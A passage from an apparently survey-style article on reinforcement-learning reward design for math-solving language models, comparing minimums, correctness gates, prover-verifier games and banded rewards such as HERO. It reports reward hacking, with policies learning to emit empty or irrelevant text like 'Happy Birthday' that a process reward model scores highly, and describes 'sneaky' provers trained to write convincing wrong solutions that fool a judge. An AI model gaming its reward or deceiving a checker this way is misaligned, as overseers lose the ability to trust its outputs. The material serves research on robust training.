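The last column is also the average reward under the minimum. Both models scored higher on it when trained with Trust-Anchored Gating than when trained on the minimum itself, probably because hardly any of their early answers were both correct and short. Credit for correct but long solutions let the models learn to solve the problems first and shorten their answers later, and the minimum removed that credit.

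In a second experiment, the extra quality was deliberately bad. It was whether the final answer was a negative number, which was true of only about 5% of the reference answers. With the minimum, the 1.7B model solved 38.7% of problems and the 4B model solved 5.1%. With Trust-Anchored Gating, they solved 49.4% and 63.2%, close to the results of training on correctness alone.

Both scores in these experiments were yes/no, so multiplying them would have given the same rewards as taking the minimum. The results are therefore evidence against any rule that gives a correct answer zero reward because it lacks a second quality. Real approval scores are usually graded and rarely exactly zero, which makes the problem milder. A designer can avoid it by giving every correct answer a reward well above the reward for wrong ones.

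The same difficulty arises when a designer multiplies several yes/no checks together. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that the product gives every partly successful answer the same reward. Averaging the checks gives a higher reward to answers that pass more of them, but it also lets passing one check make up for failing another.

### Minimums over several reward models

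Researchers have also used minimums to guard against errors in a single kind of score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. If one model wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, another may give it a lower one, which then becomes the reward.

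A larger reward model replaced human judgment, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the comparison labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They looked for overoptimization, in which the score used for training keeps rising while the larger model's score falls. When they picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, using the minimum of the five scores prevented overoptimization even with the flipped labels, but using the average did not. When they trained a policy with PPO, the minimum only reduced overoptimization. Preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the policy performed noticeably worse.

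In *Helping or Herding?*, however, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found the minimum generally worse than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. They also had to adjust the reward models before comparing them, because scores learned from comparisons have no shared zero. Combining models helped, especially when they came from separate pretraining runs, but it couldn't correct errors that all of them shared. For example, policies trained for factual consistency learned to write summaries that were too short, and every reward model rewarded them for it. A minimum over five accuracy checks would have the same limitation if all five accepted the same wrong answer.

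### Minimums over reasoning steps

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) rated a math solution by the minimum of its step scores. A process reward model scores each step for correctness, and the usual approach adds up the scores. If three steps score 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, the sum is 0.7, so the solution looks good despite the error in the middle, and more high-scoring steps would raise the total further. The minimum is −0.6, and extra steps can't raise it.

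Their method, PURE, approximates the minimum by giving low-scoring steps much more weight. For a solution with n steps, the score rᵢ of step i becomes:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

As T approaches zero, the worst step's new score approaches its original score and the others approach zero. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, the example's middle step keeps almost its full −0.6 and the other two end up near zero. The penalty then applies to the faulty step and the steps before it, but hardly at all to those after it.

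The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the best version saved during each run.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Minimum over step scores | 49.3% |
| Check of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Step minimum, plus the check on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Training with summed step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 accuracy had fallen to about 30%. The policy had learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem without solving it. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum delayed this failure, but every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed. In the main run, the share of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the reward kept rising. The process reward model gave high scores to empty answers and to irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday," and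 the policy had learned to produce them.

Checking the final answer on 10% of the problems kept training stable. The size of the accuracy gain is less certain, because nearly all of the combined method's lead over the other two methods came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the others each scored 60%. On two other starting models, the combined method led by 2 to 4 points. It added the check's result to the step scores rather than counting those scores only when the check passed.

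*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later used PURE with other process reward models and had mixed results. One small model trained on step scores averaged 4 points higher across three benchmarks than the same model trained by checking only the final answer. In other runs, the policy learned to exploit the step scores so quickly that the researchers had no usable version to test.

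## Rewarding convincing solutions only when they are correct: prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write math solutions that convince a much smaller model. They wanted to make solutions easier for people to check. In one version of the reward, the smaller model's score counted only if the solution had the right final answer.

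The smaller model, which papers call the verifier, is a judge model that reads a solution and estimates whether it is correct, so it can rate a persuasive but incorrect solution as correct. The accuracy check is a separate program.

### A game between a prover and a judge

The method builds on a game for two neural networks introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A powerful prover sends a message about a yes/no question, and a weaker judge uses it to choose an answer. The judge's goal is to answer correctly, while the prover's is to get a "yes" whether or not that is the right answer.

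In one task, a judge must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. If it does, the trained prover sends the sign's coordinates, and the judge looks there. If it doesn't, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the judge rejects it. The prover's reward doesn't include a check for correctness. The judge becomes reliable because it trains against a prover that is often trying to mislead it. Judges trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

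The judge must choose its rule for accepting messages before the prover chooses what to send. If the prover goes first, any informative message helps the judge reject false claims, so the prover does best to send nothing informative. If the judge goes first, its best choice is a rule that no false message can satisfy, because the prover will exploit any weaker rule. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks the best strategy given how the follower will respond.

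Kirchner and colleagues adapted two properties from this work to written solutions:

- Completeness: the helpful prover always writes a correct solution, and the judge accepts it.
- Soundness: the judge rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended with the right answer.

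To measure the effect on readers, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, allowing up to 45 seconds for each solution. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. After removing four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model than on those from the starting model, especially for problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a shorter account of the study, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the trained model's solutions. The time limit matters because a reader with ten minutes might judge a long solution accurately.

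Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models part of the reasoning of 12 open models and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help them less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The 12 models differ in many ways besides how much their developers trained them for correctness, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

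*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek-R1 and some similar models often mix nonsense into their reasoning, though their final responses are coherent. Much of the R1 result seems to have come from a faulty hosting service. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun with another host, in which the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3 and the model answered more questions correctly. The original author agreed that the paper didn't support some of its claims.

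### Helpful and sneaky roles

Kirchner and colleagues' solution was to train the prover and the judge in alternating rounds. They used a standard set of grade-school problems plus 100,000 synthetic ones, and gave half of the problems to each model. In the main experiment, the judge had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two phases:

1. The judge learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Its examples come from the starting prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
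2. The prover trains against this judge with PPO. A prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing.

Both models start each round from their original weights. Only the judge's training examples change, so that it can learn to catch tricks that worked in the previous round.

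Two sneaky solutions to the same problem show the effect. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The solution from round 1 was correct until the last step, where it gave 5 × 9 as 36. The solution from round 3 multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The second mistake is harder to spot because all the arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find it.

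### Two conditions that put correctness first

A solution is role-aligned if it is correct and comes from the helpful role, or if it is incorrect and comes from the sneaky role. Write q = 1 for an aligned solution and q = 0 for a misaligned one, and let v be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues' theory requires a reward r(v, q) that meets two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. Any aligned solution beats any misaligned one.
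- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among aligned solutions, the more convincing one wins.

For the helpful role, these conditions give correctness lexical priority over convincingness between single answers. They don't rank misaligned solutions against each other, so they allow a gate that gives all such solutions the same reward. They also don't apply to the average reward of a whole policy.

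Under these conditions, the researchers proved that an equilibrium in which the judge moves first exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If the helpful prover answers some problem incorrectly, then by the first condition it would gain by switching to any correct solution, so the strategies are not in equilibrium. If the judge gives some incorrect solution a score above zero, then by the second condition the sneaky prover would gain by switching to that solution from one that scores zero, so again the strategies are not in equilibrium.

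The proof assumes that a prover can use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models can use only some of these rules, and they sample their answers at random. Training is also not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that a similar guarantee for the 2021 game depends on restrictions, such as a prover whose messages involve no randomness. When they relaxed these restrictions, they found a case in which a reliable way of checking exists, but an equilibrium may be unreliable and a reliable pair of strategies may not be an equilibrium.

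### The three rewards

In the experiments, the judge's score V can be any number, and a small penalty keeps the scores centered near zero. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover:

- Correctness-gated convincingness: V if the solution is aligned, and −2 otherwise.
- Signed relative convincingness: if V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for an aligned solution and −V′ for a misaligned one. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 in both cases.
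- Convincingness alone: V, whatever the role and whether or not the solution is correct.

The table applies them to four solutions from the helpful role, with invented scores that average zero, so that V and V′ are equal.

| Solution | Judge score | Gated | Signed | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right, unconvincing | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
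| Wrong, convincing | 0.4 | −2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.7 | −2 | −1 | −0.7 |

The gated reward meets both conditions as long as all judge scores stay above −2, which they did in practice. The low constant solves the problem with negative raw scores described earlier.

The signed reward breaks the first condition. In the table, the convincing wrong solution gets −0.4, more than the −1 for the unconvincing right one. A wrong solution earns its highest reward, close to zero, when its score is just above average, so this reward doesn't encourage wrong solutions that look wrong. Kirchner and colleagues chose the −1 to put convincingness ahead of correctness because this helped training converge, and the signed reward worked best in their study.

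### What the signed reward achieved

With the signed reward, the helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and its solutions stayed coherent. By the end, it was substantially more accurate than the starting model, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as they could judge the starting model's.

The model trained with the prover-verifier game was less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone.

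The size of the loss is uncertain for two reasons. First, the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, at a version that was less accurate but easier to check, though they note that they had no principled way to choose the stopping point. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much better the game is than training for less time. Second, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because the model's practice at being wrong in the sneaky role affected its answers in the helpful one.

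The judge became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. Some attackers kept succeeding until round 4 against a judge with a thousandth of the prover's compute. When the judge had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

When the judge was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the judge did not improve over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small judge can't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a judge much like itself. They say poorly chosen settings could also explain both failures.

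Rewarding convincingness alone led to overoptimization, with the prover eventually learning to write wrong solutions that the judge scored highly. The researchers ended each round when accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. Later judges generally took longer to exploit, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

That last finding comes from a flawed pilot study, as does the finding that people had more trouble with sneaky solutions from later rounds. Ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The main finding about the helpful prover doesn't come from the pilot, but it is based on a single dataset of fairly easy problems with standardized solutions.

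### Why the gated reward trained worse

If the game is working, the sneaky prover should need more training each round to fool the judge. This happened with the signed reward, but with the gated reward the number of training steps fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only in round 5. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make its solutions convincing.

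Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky roles drifted into different styles. If helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones are mostly incorrect, the judge can score well on its training examples by recognizing the style, and it then learns little about finding mistakes.

They tested this by training a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the signed reward, the area came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

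A possible reason, judging from the formulas, is that the gate lets the sneaky prover avoid the −2 penalty with any wrong answer, however unconvincing. Under the signed reward, an unconvincing wrong answer gets −1, the same as an unconvincing right one, so the prover has to stay convincing while it learns to be wrong. That probably keeps its solutions closer in style to the helpful prover's.

The comparison between the two rewards was uneven because the researchers adjusted the mix of solutions from earlier rounds to suit the signed reward, then used the same mix for the gated one. They say the gated version may also have needed more rounds. Because its training looked worse, they never tested its solutions on people, so nobody knows whether those solutions were harder to check.

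### Gating without an opponent

The style problem depends on the sneaky role. Style becomes a clue to correctness because the judge is trained on solutions from two roles, one mostly correct and the other mostly incorrect. A developer who gates the score of a fixed reward model has no sneaky role and does not retrain the reward model. It also matters less whether the approval score separates right from wrong, because the accuracy check does so throughout training. The study is therefore weak evidence against gates in general. A milder form of the problem could still appear if a developer keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers and the wrong ones happen to share a style.

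Direct tests without an opponent are few and small. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with a language model that judged both whether a solution was correct and how good its reasoning was. Their reward for a reasoning score p, from 1 to 5, is:

- 0 if the answer is wrong
- 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the answer is right

A correct answer therefore earns at least 0.7, even with the worst reasoning score. This avoids the problem with taking the minimum, which could give correct answers no reward.

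| Rule | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a reasoning score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers get nothing | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answers can keep some reward | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| Plain weighted sum | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The ranking favors the gate, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the 151 problems in the dataset, 105 were for training, and the accuracies on the other 46 correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers. The last column shows the danger of a sum more clearly, since about a third of the wrong answers received a respectable score for reasoning.

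*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which that problem occurred. The reward added points for desirable behavior to points for correct answers, and by step 1302 the total was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights on the two kinds of points only moves the problem elsewhere, and recommends rewarding behavior only when the answer is correct.

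However, a weighted sum can work if the second score is itself tied to accuracy. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and had a smaller model continue it. The first model earned a reward if the smaller one reached the correct answer. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the first model's own answer, so the design was far from lexical priority. Accuracy was still slightly higher than with ordinary correctness training on MATH-500 (77.0% versus 76.2%), and it was also higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems (92.0% versus 89.4%).

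The smaller model can't earn the reward for a wrong answer, however persuasive the reasoning is. This is probably why the large weight did no harm. The result suggests that reasoning can become more useful to a weaker model without a loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people found the reasoning easier to follow.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested another way to avoid the loss of accuracy, using one model to solve the problem and training a second to explain the solution. Kim and Lee built a version of this, the decoupled prover-verifier game. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that it is easier to check, but must keep the solver's final answer even if it is wrong. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that end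 in a wrong one.

The translator's reward resembles the signed reward. The translator writes four versions of each solver output, and v′ is a version's judge score, standardized across the four to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

- A version that breaks its role gets −2. For the faithful translator, this means changing the solver's answer, and for the sneaky one, giving the correct answer.
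- A version that keeps its role but has an average or lower judge score also gets −2.
- Any other version gets v′, except that a faithful translation of a wrong answer gets −v′.

This design protects accuracy through the order of training instead of the size of the rewards. The solver sets the answer before the translator starts, so making the explanation more convincing can't reduce accuracy unless the translator changes the answer. On a test set of 1,024 grade-school problems, the translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time.

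| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, which is old and weak by 2026 standards, and the judge was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The second and third rows are nearly tied, as expected from the design.

The accuracy gap between the decoupled game and the ordinary one is harder to interpret. It is much wider than the gap between 60% and 80% in OpenAI's study, and Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game used different models, prompts and a different training algorithm from the original. They also stopped it at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's judge scores, while the decoupled game ran for eight rounds. They acknowledge that accuracy may also have been low because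 the prover in the ordinary game had no space to reason before writing its solution. If so, a private scratchpad might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

Kim and Lee did not run a test with people, and one of their examples shows why such a test is needed. A question asks for the total number of loans a librarian recorded over two days, with 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translation from round 8 works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Neither translation shows the addition, which is the one step that would let a reader see which answer is right.

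## Ranking answers within accepted and rejected groups: Qwen2.5-Math and HERO

Banded rewards, unlike gates, also rank the rejected answers against each other. Alibaba used such a reward to train its Qwen2.5-Math models in 2024, and Meta's HERO, from 2025, is a more elaborate version.

Each design takes its second score from a reward model trained on solutions labeled right or wrong, rather than on people's preferences, as is usual. The score is therefore closer to a second estimate of correctness than to a measure of approval. The formulas would work the same way with an ordinary approval score, but the results might differ.

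### Qwen2.5-Math's reward

Let s be the reward model's raw score and a the result of the accuracy check, 1 or 0. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give this formula:

r = σ(0.5·s) + (a − 1)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An accepted answer earns this value and a rejected answer earns this value minus 1, so accepted answers earn between 0 and 1, and rejected answers between −1 and 0. For example, an accepted answer with a poor raw score of −4 earns 0.12, and a rejected answer with a good raw score of 4 earns −0.12.

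This is a weighted sum with λ = 1. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one because any two squeezed scores differ by less than 1. Like the −7.5 in AUTORULE, the −1 has no effect under GRPO.

Every accepted answer gets a higher reward than every rejected one, but the margin can be tiny. An accepted answer with a raw score of −10 gets a reward of 0.007, and a rejected one with a raw score of 10 gets −0.007. Raising the accepted answer's raw score from −10 to 10 would add 0.99 to its reward, almost as much as the 1 point that passing the accuracy check adds at a fixed raw score.

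The sigmoid also flattens at the extremes. Accepted answers with raw scores of −2 and 2 get rewards of 0.27 and 0.73, but those with scores of 10 and 14, which are just as far apart, get 0.993 and 0.999.

To train the reward model, Yang and colleagues collected six solutions to each of 618,000 problems and labeled them by their final answers. For reinforcement learning, they kept 66,000 problems that earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and the policy wrote 32 answers to each. Groups with no correct answer should be rare at this difficulty, so ranking the rejected answers mostly added detail to groups that already gave the policy something to learn. The report evaluates finished models, which also differ in their training data, so it doesn't show how much the reward formula contributed.

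### HERO's two bands

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) starts with the check's usual rewards of 0 and 1 and spreads the answers' rewards slightly around each value (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, *Hybrid Reinforcement*, 2026; first released in October 2025).

The check first splits the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected ones. Within each subgroup, the method rescales the raw scores by their lowest and highest values:

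m = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)

The lowest-scoring answer in the subgroup gets m = 0 and the highest gets almost exactly 1, since ε is tiny. The reward is then:

- Rejected: r = −α + 2αm, which runs from −α to α.
- Accepted: r = (1 − β) + 2βm, which runs from 1 − β to 1 + β.

Tao and colleagues call this stratified normalization. They allow α and β to take any value above 0 and up to 1, but not every choice keeps the bands apart. The best rejected answer earns α and the worst accepted answer earns 1 − β, so right answers stay ahead only if α < 1 − β, or:

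α + β < 1

With α = β = 0.6, the best rejected answer would earn 0.6 and the worst accepted one 0.4. The experiments stayed far from this limit, setting both values to 0.05 for easily checked problems and 0.1 for others. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explicitly state the same condition for a similar reward in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*.

### One group by hand

Suppose a policy writes four answers and the check accepts two. The table uses invented raw scores, with α = β = 0.05 for HERO.

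| Answer | Check | Raw score | Qwen2.5-Math reward | HERO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepted | 4.00 | 0.881 | 0.95 |
| B | Accepted | 4.01 | 0.881 | 1.05 |
| C | Rejected | 7.00 | −0.029 | 0.05 |
| D | Rejected | −2.00 | −0.731 | −0.05 |

For answer B, m is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so the reward is 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05. Both formulas put A and B ahead of C, although C has the highest raw score.

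The two methods differ in how they treat small gaps in raw score. B scores only 0.01 higher than A, but HERO gives B 0.1 more reward, the same advantage that C gets over D for a lead of 9 points. The Qwen2.5-Math formula gives B about 0.0005 more reward than A. HERO's scaling always places a subgroup's highest and lowest scores at opposite ends of the band, even if the difference between them is noise.

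In a mixed group like this one, a difference of 0.1 is small compared with the gap of 0.9 between the bands. But if the check accepts every answer, only the stretched differences remain, and GRPO magnifies them into full-sized advantages when it divides by the group's spread.

If the check accepts only one answer, that answer has both the lowest and the highest score in its subgroup, so the scaling sets m = 0 and the answer earns 0.95, the bottom of its band. The only correct solution to a hard problem therefore never earns a quality bonus, though it still earns a much higher reward than the rejected answers.

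### Weighting the prompts

HERO also gives some prompts more weight. Let d be the standard deviation of the raw scores for one prompt's answers, and d̄ its running average across prompts. The method multiplies every reward for that prompt by:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(d − d̄)))

In the paper's main text, the weights range from 0.5 to 2, with k = 5. With these settings, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25, one with a spread half a point above average gets 1.89, and one half a point below gets 0.61. The appendix lists a range of 0.4 to 3 and k = 6 for the experiments. Tao and colleagues reason that a prompt with widely scattered scores is difficult and that the policy can learn more from it.

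All answers to a prompt get the same weight, so the weighting doesn't change their order. The weight also cancels out if the algorithm then divides by the spread of the group's rewards, as standard GRPO does. It can affect training only if the software applies it after that division or skips the division. The paper calls the method "advantage reweighting", which suggests that the weighting comes after the division.

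### What HERO's comparisons found

Tao and colleagues drew their training problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection. They had a model attempt 40,000 problems, then sampled 2,000 where its answer passed the check, which they call easy to verify, and 2,000 where its answer failed, which they call hard to verify. The hard set probably mixes problems whose answers have awkward formats with problems the model got wrong.

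The HERO paper compares HERO with training on the check alone and on the reward model alone. The reward model is AceMath-7B-RM, which has 7 billion parameters. The easy tests are four math benchmarks that a program can grade. The hard tests are the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math and a separate set of about 750 textbook questions. A GPT model graded the hard tests by comparing each answer with the reference. The table shows average accuracy for two starting models.

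| Starting model | Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Easy to check | Easy | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Easy to check | Hard | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Hard to check | Easy | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Hard to check | Hard | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easy to check | Easy | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% |
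| OctoThinker-8B | Easy to check | Hard | 28.7% | 30.3% | 32.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to check | Easy | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to check | Hard | 30.9% | 27.8% | 34.6% |

HERO had the highest average in every row, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The largest lead came mostly from HardVerify-Math, where the Qwen model scored 73.2% with HERO and 61.0% with the check alone. But when the OctoThinker model trained on easily checked problems, it scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4%) than with the check alone (31.6%).

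HERO also learned faster. On MATH500, one of the easy tests, its score passed 80% within 30 training steps, while the check-only run took about 300 to reach that level.

Training the Qwen model on the hard-to-check problems with the check alone left it at 47.4% on the easy tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. The check probably rejected every answer to many of these problems, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. HERO reached 56.8%, but the reward model alone reached 55.1%, so most of the improvement here seems to come from the graded score rather than the bands.

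The bands do protect against a failure of the reward model, though. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in about 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from around 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, then to almost zero. The reward-model results in the table must therefore come from versions saved before the collapse or from runs that avoided it. With easily checked problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

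This reward model was fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Tao and colleagues measured how well it separated accepted from rejected answers to the same prompt, the median area under the ROC curve was 0.92. In 13.7% of groups, however, it did about as well as guessing. Under HERO, the reward model's errors can move an answer only within its band.

### Grading the rejected answers

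The most important experiment for choosing between gates and bands tested each band separately. Tao and colleagues trained the Qwen model on easily checked problems and let the reward-model score affect rewards within the accepted group, the rejected group, both or neither.

| Graded answers | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Accepted only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
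| Rejected only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Grading only the rejected answers added 2.0 points on the easy tests and 6.2 on HardVerify-Math, while grading only the accepted ones added 0.9 and 3.0. A pure gate keeps only the grading of accepted answers, which is the less useful of the two signals. Differences of about a point between rows mean little, however, because the "neither" row is about that much higher than the check-only result in the main comparison.

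Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in software engineering. They trained Qwen3-14B as an agent, a model that works in a code repository with developer tools, to fix reported bugs. Unit tests served as the accuracy check. The policy also acted as judge, comparing pairs of its own attempts at the same task that had both passed or both failed. From these comparisons, the method computed a score q between −1 and 1 for each attempt, and the reward was:

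- Failed: a₀q
- Passed: 1 + a₁q

In the main experiments, a₀ was 0.15 and a₁ was 0, so only the failed attempts were graded by quality. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Graded attempts | Average share solved | Solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passed only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Failed only | 33.2% | 46.6% |
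| Both | 33.1% | 44.6% |

When Wu and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random ones of the same size, the average was 30.9%, so the gain seems to depend on the ranking and not just on having unequal rewards. The gains are modest, and the researchers measured variation in them by repeating the evaluation but not the training. Judging also lengthened training by about 20%.

Grading rejected answers probably helps for two reasons. First, it gives the policy something to learn from groups with no accepted answer, because some failures come closer to success than others. Second, some rejected answers are correct, and a good reward model ranks them at the top of the lower band. In a test by Tao and colleagues on hard-to-check problems, three rule-based checks accepted only 10% to 68% of the correct answers.

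Near misses seem more likely to explain the result of HERO's band experiment, because it used training problems on which an earlier answer had passed the check. Wrongly rejected answers may matter more when the training set includes hard-to-check problems. With training problems split evenly between easy-to-check and hard-to-check, HERO scored 58.8% on easy-to-check tests and 64.1% on hard-to-check ones. A method without bands, which replaced the rule-based check with a yes/no verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did almost as well, at 58.0% and 63.3%.

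Neither study tested ranking wrong answers in the lower band by human approval. HERO's reward model learned to recognize correct solutions. Wu and colleagues gave their judge the reference fix and told it to look for progress toward the real bug and to ignore confidence and writing style. Ranking by human approval might instead put the most persuasive wrong answers first.

In a small test of Tu, Li and Wen's H²R reward, described earlier, giving wrong answers no reward also worked better, although the difference could be due to chance. A cautious design would rank rejected answers by a score tied to correctness and use human approval only for accepted ones.

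### Band width and plain sums

Tao and colleagues also varied the width of the bands for the Qwen model. The first two result columns in the table come from training on easily checked problems, and the last two come from training on the half-and-half mix.

| α and β | Easy tests, easy training | HardVerify-Math, easy training | Easy tests, mixed training | HardVerify-Math, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
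| 0.05 | 62.0% | 73.2% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 69.8% | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.2 | 59.4% | 68.6% | 58.1% | 69.6% |

Narrow bands worked best where the check was reliable. A medium width worked best with the mix, where the check rejects more answers and more groups have no accepted answer. Tao and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the extra information in the reward-model score and its noise.

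Even the widest bands leave a reward gap of 0.6 between the highest-scoring rejected answer and the lowest-scoring accepted one. Accuracy on the easy tests still fell from 62.0% to 59.4% as the bands widened, which is no better than without grading answers within either group. So two rewards can both score every accepted answer above every rejected one and still train policies of different accuracy.

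Adding the two signals without bands didn't help, as the results were close to those for the check alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, the Qwen model scored 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easy tests, and between 60.2% and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math. HERO without its prompt weights, which is the fairer comparison, scored 60.8% on the easy tests and 69.4% on HardVerify-Math. The prompt weights raised those scores by a further 1.2 and 3.8 points.

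HERO's reward is also a sum of the check's result and a second score, so the difference lies in how it scales that score.

A larger reward model made little difference within the bands. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the easy-test score from 62.0% to 62.8% and lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2% to 71.4%.

### Other ways to scale the scores

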